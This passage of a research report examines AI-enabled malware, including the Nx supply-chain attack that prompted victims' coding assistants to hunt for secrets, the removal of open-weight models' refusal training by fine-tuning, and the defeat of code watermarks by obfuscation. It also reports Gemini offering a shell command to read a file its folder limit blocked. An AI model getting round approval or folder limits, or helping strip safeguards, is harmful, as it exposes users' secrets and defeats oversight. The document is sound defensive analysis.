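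The attacker also has to deliver the model. Raz and colleagues considered building a full compiler into their program so that it could run generated code, but this increased its size to about 90 MB for each operating system. They chose a small interpreter instead, which kept it to about 10 MB. Adding a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model would make the program roughly 75 times larger. That is too large for an ordinary email attachment, so the malware would probably have to download the model after the infection.

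Speed is also a constraint. A typical model has to read nearly all its weights from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A laptop that can read 50 GB a second could produce at most 12 or 13 tokens a second with a 4 GB model, so a 500-token script would take about 40 seconds of heavy work. Monitoring software could detect that work even if the owner didn't notice it.

### Ransomware 3.0 used a separate server

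ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as ransomware that used an OpenAI open-weight model "locally via the Ollama API". But ESET also explained, according to The Hacker News (2025), that PromptLock doesn't download the model. The attacker can instead relay requests from the victim's network to a server that runs it.

The prototype's models similarly ran on a separate server, which had 500 GB of memory and two data-center GPUs, and the test victims sent requests to it over a local network. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can do without an AI provider, but it doesn't show that the victim's machine could run the model. In a real attack, defenders could also block the server's address.

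An attacker who chose a smaller model would also identify fewer sensitive files. Raz and colleagues hid ten sensitive files among ordinary ones on each machine. Both models wrote code that found nearly all the files, but they were worse at identifying the sensitive ones. The 20-billion-parameter model identified 63% of them on average, and the 120-billion-parameter model 69%. On the industrial controller these figures fell to 38% and 48%, probably because its important files held machine settings rather than obviously private information.

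The models differed more on encryption. The larger one wrote correct code for the chosen cipher every time, while the smaller one did so in only one of the eight runs in which its code executed successfully. Raz and colleagues think the attacker could usually allow for the mistakes when decrypting the files, but that in rare cases the encryption would be weak or impossible to reverse. Victims might then recover their files without paying, or pay and get nothing back.

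The attack also relied heavily on human planning. The researchers fixed the order of its four phases and wrote the prompt for each task. The encryption prompt included pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-English. The model chose among three predefined kinds of attack: stealing, encrypting or destroying files. The choice was as expected in every run but one, when the smaller model chose to steal files as well as encrypt them.

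### An 8-billion-parameter model in an attack loop

*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) gave a smaller model more freedom. The study tested whether a local model could replace the person who operates a remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control a machine from a distance. The model had 8 billion parameters and had been tuned for security work. Its target was Metasploitable2, a practice system with many deliberate security holes.

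A conventional program, the controller, scanned the target and ranked the services it found by how promising they looked. The model then proposed a command. The controller blocked commands with obvious faults, ran the rest and returned the results. The model could try again a limited number of times. A task counted as complete only if the model got verified command-line access through the service.

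The model completed 6 of 55 tasks (10.9%) over three runs. It broke in through the same two services each time. One gave full control to anyone who connected, and the controller had already listed it first. When an approach failed, the model often proposed a slightly reworded version of the same command.

You et al. acknowledge that this proves little. They didn't run the controller without the model, and they think it might have achieved both successes just by working down its ranked list. The model may therefore have contributed nothing. It may also have seen instructions for attacking Metasploitable2 during training, since people have published them online for years.

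They still argue that a success rate of one in ten could be dangerous, because an automated attack costs almost nothing to repeat on thousands of machines. But 10.9% is the share of services that the model broke into on one target, not its chance of success on each attempt. It failed to break into the other services in every run, so repeating the attack probably wouldn't have worked on them. Attacking more machines would help only if some of them had a similarly easy way in, and conventional tools can already find many of those.

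The experiment provides even less evidence about malware on a victim's machine. You et al. built no implant (the part of an attack that stays on an infected machine) and ran both the model and the controller on the attacker's side. They measured only 35 to 47 MB of memory use, but that was for the controller's container. The model itself would need at least 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

### Models small enough to hide

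Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested models that malware could more plausibly carry. They had seven open-weight models, with between about 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, write code for two tasks, listing the contents of folders and creating a backdoor. The models wrote in Python, which is common in training data, and in Lua, which is much rarer. Software then checked each program and ran it in a sandbox to see whether it worked.

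The main measure was pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts works. The researchers estimated it from ten attempts. If *c* of the ten succeed, then

pass@5 = 1 − C(10 − *c*, 5) ÷ C(10, 5)

where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from *n*. This is a generous measure. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts scores 50%, and one that succeeds twice scores 78%.

The researchers also varied how much help the prompt gave. A basic prompt stated the task, while an algorithmic prompt set out the steps for solving it. Either could come with worked examples. These are the pass@5 results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B:

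| Task | Basic prompt | Basic, with examples | Algorithm | Algorithm, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List folders, Python | 72% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| List folders, Lua | 30% | 0% | 91% | 100% |
| Backdoor, Python | 5% | 0% | 43% | 100% |
| Backdoor, Lua | 0% | 0% | 90% | 99% |

The model came close to 100% on listing folders in Python when the prompt added examples alone. In the other three cases, it needed both the algorithm and examples to come that close. Asking it to reason first raised the basic prompt's score on the Python backdoor to 43%.

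The algorithm made smaller models worse. On the Python folder task, the score of a 500-million-parameter model fell from 81% to 20%, and the score of a 360-million-parameter model fell from 54% to zero. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters stayed at or near zero throughout.

These results could understate what an attacker might achieve, because Hortea and colleagues didn't train the models further on the tasks, and the strongest model dates from 2024. But the models ran uncompressed on a server's graphics processor with 32 GB of memory. The researchers didn't test whether a compressed version would perform as well, or how conspicuous it would be on an ordinary computer. They conclude that the models they tested still require too much computing power for widespread use in malware.

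#### Why supplying the algorithm matters

Someone who can write down every step of a program has done most of the design work, and the model only has to translate the steps into code. Malware built this way would fail the fixed-answer test, because its author could store the finished code instead of having a model generate it.

The pass@5 measure does not account for some further human help. Malware that makes five attempts needs a way to recognize the one that works. In the design Hortea and colleagues propose, the malware runs tests on the generated code and sends any errors back to the model. The malware's author would have to write those tests in advance, as well as the steps and the examples. An analyst could find all of this text in the malware.

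Generating new code on each machine would still help disguise the malware, but the model can do that without making any decisions about the attack.

A better test of autonomy would give the model a goal and then change the conditions in a way its author hadn't foreseen. The researchers came close to this in one part of the study, when they told the models which software libraries they could and couldn't use. A program might face similar limits on a victim's machine that lacks the usual libraries. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score for listing folders in Python fell from 72% to zero, or from 100% to 38% when the prompt included examples. A model that fails when it can't use the obvious method would be a poor replacement for a human operator.

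### Borrowed assistants in the Nx attack

Attackers have had more practical success with AI tools that victims had already installed. Nx, a tool for building software, is installed about 6 million times a week. On August 26, 2025, an attacker used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of it. They stayed available for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack.

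The malware ran when somebody installed the package. Conventional code collected secrets such as login tokens for GitHub, where many programmers keep their code. The malware also looked for three coding assistants, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to list files that might contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded what it had collected to public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts.

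These repositories gave researchers an unusual record of how the assistants had responded. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. About half the victims had at least one of the assistants. On some machines the assistant couldn't answer because it was out of credit or had invalid login details.

Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions, and Gemini refused less often. These are among the few refusal rates measured in a real malware attack. The attacker needed only one good answer from each machine, so a refusal could stop the AI part of the theft on that machine, but most requests to Claude were not refused.

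GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, examined 366 machines on which the malware had tried to use an assistant. The assistant produced the requested list of files on only 95 (26%). GitGuardian says many assistants refused, but not how many of the 271 failures were refusals. It found assistants on a third of the infected machines, whereas Wiz found them on half, so the two samples or methods must have differed.

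The assistants added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI searches led to, while the attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000. Many assistants searched only the folder containing Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. An ordinary file search would have run on every victim's machine, including those without an assistant. Wiz suggests that AI made the malware more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, but less reliable.

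#### QUIETVAULT and Nx are probably one case

QUIETVAULT also uses AI tools on the victim's machine, and it closely resembles the Nx malware in other ways. Google reports that it steals GitHub and npm tokens (npm is the service that distributes packages such as Nx) and publishes what it finds on GitHub. According to a later incident summary from Wiz, the malicious Nx package installed QUIETVAULT. The two names should therefore not count as separate evidence that criminals are using victims' AI assistants.

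According to the same summary, an intruder later used a stolen GitHub token to get into one organization's systems and took over its cloud environment within about 72 hours. The summary says the AI tool helped collect the credentials, but Wiz's detailed analysis says the malware extracted GitHub tokens directly. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) refers only to "attempted" AI assistance. The intrusion might well have happened without the AI tool.

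### Approval and folder limits

Coding assistants normally ask the user before doing anything risky. The Nx malware avoided this by starting each assistant in a mode that skips the questions. Deepwatch, another security company, notes that the assistants' makers document these modes publicly. The modes exist so that programmers can leave an assistant working on a long task without approving every step.

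The approval system still stopped the malware in some cases. Wiz found that on some machines, Claude required approval before entering the mode that skips approval, and the request failed because nobody was there to approve it. This protects people who have never used the mode, but may not help those who have already accepted it.

Assistants may also work only in the folder where the user starts them. These limits stopped almost a quarter of the interactions with Gemini in Wiz's sample. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) ran four versions of the attacker's prompt on an isolated Mac to test such protections.

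The first version of the request openly named wallets and keys. Claude refused it every time, while Gemini complied every time and listed 37,810 files. The attacker then presented the request as an authorized security test, and in McCarty's trial Claude carried it out. Wiz found that this wording had led to refusals in the real attack, so its effect evidently varied. A third version looked like an ordinary file search. It succeeded in 2 of 10 runs with Claude and never with Gemini, whose folder limit blocked it.

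McCarty used one computer and ran some versions only a few times, so the exact rates are unreliable. The trials show that the same prompt could get different results on the same machine. In one run, Gemini reported that its file-reading tool couldn't open a file outside the permitted folder, and offered to display the contents with a shell command instead. A folder limit on one tool gives little protection if the assistant has another tool that the limit doesn't cover.

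The operating system's limits are harder to avoid. When Gemini searched the Mac's disk, macOS denied it access to many protected locations, particularly in the user's Library folder. Gemini couldn't get around this by running a different command, though it could still list thousands of files elsewhere.

None of these limits prevents the malware from searching for files itself, and if it runs under the user's account, it can usually open the same files as the assistant. Approval and folder limits were designed mainly to protect people from an assistant's mistakes. A hostile program on the same account may be able to change the assistant's settings or give the approval itself. A stronger safeguard would let an organization's administrator disable the mode that skips approval and store that setting where ordinary programs can't change it.

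### Who may call a local model

A model built into an operating system could save an attacker from delivering several gigabytes of weights. Hortea et al. cite a proof of concept by Oesch et al. in which an attacker uses the computing power and software on a victim's machine to run or call a model. You et al. note that Google has been expanding its tools for running small models on Android and iOS devices and in web pages, so more machines are likely to have models or software that an attacker could use.

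Only the operating system could then control access to the model. It could require programs to get the user's permission before using the model, as phones do for the camera and microphone. It could also record which program made each request and limit each program's background requests. These controls wouldn't depend on detecting harmful prompts, which is an advantage when malware requests only a routine command.

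Permission prompts would work best against malware that has no obvious reason to use AI. A fake invoice that asks to use the device's language model should make a user suspicious. However, PROMPTSTEAL sometimes posed as an AI image generator, and Raz and colleagues expect attackers to hide malicious prompts in programs that people install as AI tools. A user who installs such a program would expect it to ask for access to a model, and would probably agree.

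Permission checks also work only if the operating system can tell programs apart. A local model that accepts requests from any program on the machine can't distinguish malware from the user's text editor. Even with a check, malware that takes control of an approved program could make requests as that program. An attacker can also bypass the built-in model and its permissions by bringing a separate model, if the machine has enough memory to run it.

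## Tamper resistance in open-weight models

Attackers who run their own copy of an open-weight model, on the victim's machine or a rented server, can alter it first. They can also leave out any filters the developer publishes with it. Only the safeguards built into the weights come with every copy, so their value depends on how hard they are to remove.

### What the term means

No safeguard can survive unlimited changes to a model's weights, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could train a new model from scratch. A useful definition of tamper resistance therefore requires that a model's performance on harmful tasks stay below a stated level after an attacker changes the weights using stated methods and no more than a stated amount of data and computing power. The model must also remain good at ordinary tasks, because otherwise a model with random weights could meet the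 definition.

Let θ be the released weights, *A* the set of attacks within the budget, and *H* the performance on harmful tasks. The condition is then

max *H*(*a*(θ)) ≤ *h*, over all attacks *a* in *A*

where *a*(θ) is the altered model and *h* is the stated level. The formula uses the maximum because an attacker can try several attacks and keep the best result.

Researchers usually state the attacker's computing budget in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly using a small batch of examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) gives 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit. It excludes attackers who have the computing budget for a large part of the original training, since they could build an unprotected model anyway.

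In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare such limits with the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools.

The altered model must also stay useful to the attacker. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that seemed very harmful but had lost most of their ability. Qwen3-8B's score on the general test, for example, fell from 59% to 18%.

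*TamperTest*, another benchmark, measures a model's safety and ability throughout fine-tuning, not just before and after. An attacker can stop at any step, so testing only the final version could miss a more dangerous earlier version.

### Why refusal is easy to remove

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first stage in which it processes a huge collection of text. Refusal training later teaches the model to decline certain requests, but it doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. An attacker only has to stop the model from declining, which takes far less training than teaching it a new subject.

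Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether extra training could remove the model's refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, while its scores on tests such as graduate-level science questions stayed about the same.

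Many attackers won't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A company can also accidentally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on the company's own harmless data.

### Training a model against simulated attacks

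Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make safeguards last by attacking the model repeatedly during training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), works as follows when the aim is to suppress dangerous knowledge:

1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text.
2. The training program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back.
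3. It measures how the attacked version handles hazardous text, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would leave the model more uncertain about what comes next.
4. In the same adjustment, it keeps the model's predictions and internal activity on ordinary text close to what they were.
5. It repeats the cycle 750 times with varied attacks.

The program looks for weights θ that minimize

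λ₁ × (average harm measure after a simulated attack on θ) + λ₂ × (error on ordinary text)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and usefulness. The choice of harm measure turned out to be important. When the researchers rewarded the model for increasing the attacker's error, it learned to do so only during the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty held the attacker back for the whole of the simulated attack.

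The researchers applied TAR to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran more than 20 fine-tuning attacks on each version. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR model after attacks, on average | General knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
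| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

TAR's results were much better than those of earlier safeguards. With the best of the earlier ones, the model scored 61.3% on biosecurity and 41.3% on cybersecurity after the same attacks. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 7 to 13 percentage points.

TAR did less to protect refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

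### What happened when other researchers repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues used the same code to rerun three of the original attacks on the biosecurity version of TAR. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the randomness in training. The best run of each attack raised the model's score above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. An attacker could therefore have defeated TAR by repeating an attack that had failed the first time.

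Small changes to the training settings made the attacks more reliable. TAR's protection seemed to depend partly on making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which is similar to the weakness its designers had tried to avoid.

The way the researchers asked the questions also affected the scores. The first public version of TAR scored near 25% in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues used the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. A second version fixed this problem but was overcautious about harmless biology questions.

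In the most damaging test, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text that it was supposed to remember, none of it hazardous. The model recovered most of its score on the dangerous questions. It couldn't have learned the missing facts from that text, so it must have retained them.

Qi and colleagues also criticized averaging results across attacks. In the biosecurity tests, 20 of the 28 attacks they counted were variations of one approach using the same data, so a good average mainly showed that TAR resisted many similar attacks. They still credited TAR with early progress on a hard problem and acknowledged that such methods may make attacks harder in some cases.

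#### Newer tests of refusal

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering, tuning each attack to the model. They rated the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. Five of the models had special defenses against tampering, and TAR had the clearest effect. It lowered the score under the most effective attack by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on a test of general ability, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

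They then applied seven defenses to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some defenses did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful examples. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defenses could help a company that accidentally weakens its model's refusals, but an attacker has no reason to stay within those limits.

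Attackers can also use methods other than fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that simple, well-known methods raised the success rate of harmful requests to two kinds of defended model from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights.

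Defenses tend to perform worse in outside tests than their developers claim. Papers that introduce a defense often report that it survives thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts the best result confirmed by other researchers at several hundred steps. It also names gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model for which pre-release fine-tuning attacks are known to have been published. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that developers thoroughly test what their models can do once the safeguards are removed.

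### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learns something, an attacker can't bring it back with a few steps of fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data.

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats.
2. A program searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of the terms. More than 90% of the documents passed this check and needed no further review.
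3. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all the documents that failed. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed some of them and put the harmless ones back.
4. The researchers trained new models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained, repeating some of it so that every model processed the same amount of text.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

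To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also didn't raise their scores on dangerous biology, whereas TAR had failed a similar test.

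#### How much protection 10,000 steps gives

The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that it cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think getting good training material would be harder, and note that the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

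An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. A second safeguard, added after training, prevented this, but every combination of defenses they tested failed when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage.

Filtering training data doesn't always work either. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut, and found no substantial difference in biology performance. The remaining half may still be enough for a model to learn from.

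Other research suggests that filtering training data more finely could be more effective in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and word fragments about it instead of whole documents. The effect grew with model size, and for the largest models filtering slowed learning of the subject by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. But those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The protein study measures durability by the computing power needed to recover a lost ability, which makes an attacker's effort easier to compare than a count of steps does.

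### Does this apply to malware?

Nearly all the evidence for filtering training data comes from biology or medicine. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. It seems to work poorly for general tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. In other researchers' experiments, removing toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

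The knowledge that run-time malware needs is common and unspecialized. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, needs only standard Windows commands such as `systeminfo` and `xcopy`, which appear in many manuals, forums and scripts. Removing enough training text to keep a model from learning these commands would also make the model useless to administrators and most programmers.

Filtering would be equally easy to reverse, because anyone can download large amounts of ordinary code for free. O'Brien and colleagues' best argument for its durability depends on dangerous biology data being expensive to collect. A malware author can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt, much as Hortea and colleagues gave small models the steps of a program and worked examples.

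A narrower filter could target material on breaking into systems or hiding from antivirus software. This might hinder a program such as PROMPTFLUX, which needs code that antivirus software won't recognize, but defenders study the same material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to beneficial ones, and gives offensive hacking and defensive security as its example.

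#### The tests on cybersecurity

TAR's cybersecurity result is the closest to direct evidence of tamper resistance in this field. The defended model averaged 28.6% after the attacks, only slightly better than guessing. Qi and colleagues reexamined only the biosecurity version. The cybersecurity version relies on the same method, but they didn't show that it fails in the same way.

Even if that result held up, it would be weak evidence about malware. The questions test expert security knowledge, and a model could get them all wrong and still write a command that copies a folder. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would check whether the defended model writes the commands that PROMPTSTEAL needs, before and after tampering, and compare its performance on an administrator's normal work.

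Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on 264 challenges from hacking competitions to increase its practical hacking ability, not to protect it from tampering. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Most of its failures came from general problems such as managing time and using tools. The model was released in 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

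In the test, the unmodified model refused none of the hacking tasks, so making its refusals permanent would not have changed the result. The tasks were competition challenges, which are legal, so there was little reason to refuse them, but malware can make its requests look just as innocent.

In the New York University ransomware experiment, the program could encrypt files even when the larger model refused to read them out. Perfect tamper resistance would have preserved those refusals but would not have stopped the encryption.

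#### Misleading answers

Some defenses are meant to mislead attackers rather than refuse them. *Fool's Gold* (2026) uses deception against attacks that remove a model's safeguards, and other researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology documents to their training data and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

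Deception is also less promising against malware. Someone following a false laboratory procedure might lose weeks before noticing the mistake, but a program that receives a faulty command can often detect the failure within seconds, then query the model again or switch to another.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) is instead about stopping a released model from acquiring a chosen ability in later training. That makes sense for an ability the model doesn't yet have, but a model that is useful for programming already has the abilities that PROMPTSTEAL needs.

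### Copies that nobody can recall

Even if a developer solved these problems and released a model that no attacker could alter, attackers could still use the models they had already downloaded.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after finding that the new one was excessively flattering and could encourage self-harm. It could do this because the model ran on its own servers. OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A company can stop distributing an open-weight model, but it can't delete or update the copies that other people hold.

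Attackers can still use older, unprotected models, so new protection helps only with tasks those models can't do well enough. Every developer of a model that can do those tasks would also have to adopt the protection, since attackers could choose any new model that lacked it.

Developers also can't fix a weak safeguard in copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. Google could strengthen Gemini after finding PROMPTFLUX, and the change could affect existing copies of the malware. But when TAR's developers released an improved version, anyone who had downloaded the first one could keep using it. A safeguard in open weights therefore has to withstand attacks that people invent years after its release.

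Protecting new open-weight models could eventually help against attacks that look for new software flaws, even though unprotected copies of older models remain available. Open-weight models have been improving quickly, and some estimates put them only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An attacker who uses an old model to look for new flaws has to compete with defenders who use better models to find and fix them, so the unprotected copies become much less useful for this kind of attack over time.

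Simple run-time tasks don't get harder in this way. Copying a folder will probably require much the same command in five years. The best of the small models that Hortea and colleagues tested dates from 2024 and could list folders reliably with enough help from the prompt. An attacker could keep using it as long as the task stays the same.

The recall argument is weaker for abilities that no small open-weight model has yet. In the same tests, the small models needed detailed instructions and often failed when they couldn't use the obvious method. A model that fits on an ordinary laptop and can plan an attack without such help would be much more useful to a malware author, and its developer could protect it before the first release. But the missing skills are mostly general ones, such as planning and recovering from errors. Legitimate users want these skills too, so developers are working to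 improve them and are unlikely to filter them out.

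## Watermarking generated code and commands

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that might help investigators trace code or commands to the model afterward, if they have enough text and nobody has changed it much. Unlike refusal and account controls, which can keep an attacker from getting a useful answer, a watermark doesn't block the output.

### How a text watermark works

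In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed the method on which many later watermarks build. It repeats three steps for each token that the model generates:

1. The provider's software combines a secret key with the previous token to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction *g* of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
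3. The software raises the score of every green token by the same amount, then picks the next token using the adjusted scores. If several tokens would do about equally well, the result is usually a green one. If only one token makes sense, the model still generates it, even if it is red.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. If a text of *T* tokens contains *s* green ones, the detector calculates

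z = (*s* − *gT*) ÷ √(*Tg*(1 − *g*))

Text written without the key should contain about *gT* green tokens, and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds that. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which about one in 30,000 unmarked texts exceeds by chance.

Suppose that *g* is 0.5 and that 70% of the tokens in a marked text are green. A 20-token command then gives z = (14 − 10) ÷ √5, or about 1.8, which is far below the threshold. A 400-token script gives z = (280 − 200) ÷ 10 = 8, which is overwhelming evidence. The length needed to reach the threshold rises steeply as the share of green tokens falls:

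| Share of green tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 |
| 70% | 100 |
| 60% | 400 |
| 55% | 1,600 |

A single command is therefore too short to test reliably. `ls *.py` is only about four tokens. Even if all four were green, z would be 2, and one in 16 unmarked texts of that length would score as high. Lowering the threshold would cause too many false alarms. About 6% of unmarked 20-token commands contain 14 or more green tokens by chance, so a company whose computers run a million such commands a day would get nearly 60,000 false alarms.

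An investigator could test many recovered commands together, but this helps only if the commands differ. The same pair of tokens always gets the same color, so a second copy of a command adds no evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. PROMPTSTEAL sends the same prompts from every machine, so commands from 100 victims might provide little more evidence than commands from one.

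### Why code is harder to mark than prose

In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests on news-style prose, the detector recognized 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages. But code gives a model fewer choices than prose does. For example, almost anyone asked for a command to list Python files would write `ls *.py`, so there is hardly any room for a watermark.

Raising the green scores further produces more green tokens but also breaks programs. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the correct next word was `sum`. The watermark had put `sum` on the red list and `mean` on the green list, so the model wrote `mean` and the program failed.

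Lee and colleagues' alternative, SWEET, marks only the tokens where the model has several plausible options, and its detector counts only those. They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random marked sample above a random unmarked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. When each watermark was allowed to reduce the number of working programs by about a tenth, SWEET scored 0.943, 0.873 and 0.815 on three sets of Python tasks, compared with 0.822, 0.718 and 0.627 for the original method. On the hardest set, SWEET recognized only 38% of marked programs at a false-alarm rate below 5%.

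Many of the free choices in code are variable names, which an attacker can change without affecting what the program does. When Lee and colleagues renamed every variable in a sample of marked programs, SWEET's AUROC fell to about 0.8. Reformatting also disturbs the pattern. Each token's color depends on the token before it, so one change can affect two tokens.

In *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024) found that watermarks were hard to detect in short code, even when it was unedited. Functions averaged about 100 tokens, and the detector recognized fewer than 30% of them. Testing three functions together raised the detection rate to 79% for the original method with the Llama-7B model. After five simple edits, such as renaming variables or adding lines that do nothing, the rate fell to between 22% and 58%, depending on the kind of edit.

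### Obfuscation and rewriting

Programmers have long used obfuscation tools, which make code hard to read without changing what it does. In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied ordinary obfuscation tools to code watermarked with three methods, including SWEET and Google's SynthID. The detectors then did little better than guessing, with all but nine of 1,280 AUROC results between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

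The study also gives a theoretical reason for this. Obfuscation makes many small changes that preserve the program's behavior, and after enough random changes the result no longer depends on which version it started from. If the possible results contain about as many green tokens as ordinary code, the detector will flag marked code no more often than unmarked code. The researchers assume this condition, but it held for 96% of the 1,620 programs they tested. The argument covers watermarks that depend on short runs of neighboring tokens, as most well-known ones do.

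Newer methods try to tie the mark to something more stable than the exact preceding tokens. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) uses the output of a small network trained to recognize equivalent pieces of code. The mark carries an eight-bit number. After the researchers renamed every variable and function in code from two models, the detector recovered 82% to 84% of the bits. After they changed the structure of code from a third model, it recovered 64%.

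These figures are less impressive than they look, because guessing would get 50% of the bits right. If errors are independent, a detector that gets each bit right 84% of the time recovers the whole eight-bit number about 25% of the time (0.84⁸ ≈ 0.25), and one that gets each bit right 64% of the time recovers it about 3% of the time. Xu and colleagues also excluded attackers who have another model regenerate the code.

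*RoCoMark*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from that of *Disappearing Ink*, addresses that kind of rewriting. Their method adds a four-bit mark to finished code by changing variable names and the form of statements. During training, one language model repeatedly rewrites the marked code while the watermark adapts. In tests with five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average AUROC after rewriting was 0.742. More than 99% of programs still passed their tests after marking.

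In the test with one of these models, the detector recognized 46% of rewritten programs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of unmarked ones. It did better than the two earlier methods in the same comparison, but it is too unreliable for an investigation. If 10 of an analyst's 1,000 files carried the mark, the detector would correctly flag about five files and wrongly flag about 46.

*CLASP* (2025) reports better results against rewriting by GPT-4o, but its detector compares the suspect code with the most likely original. A provider would therefore need a collection of originals to search, and it might not need a watermark if it had kept its customers' code.

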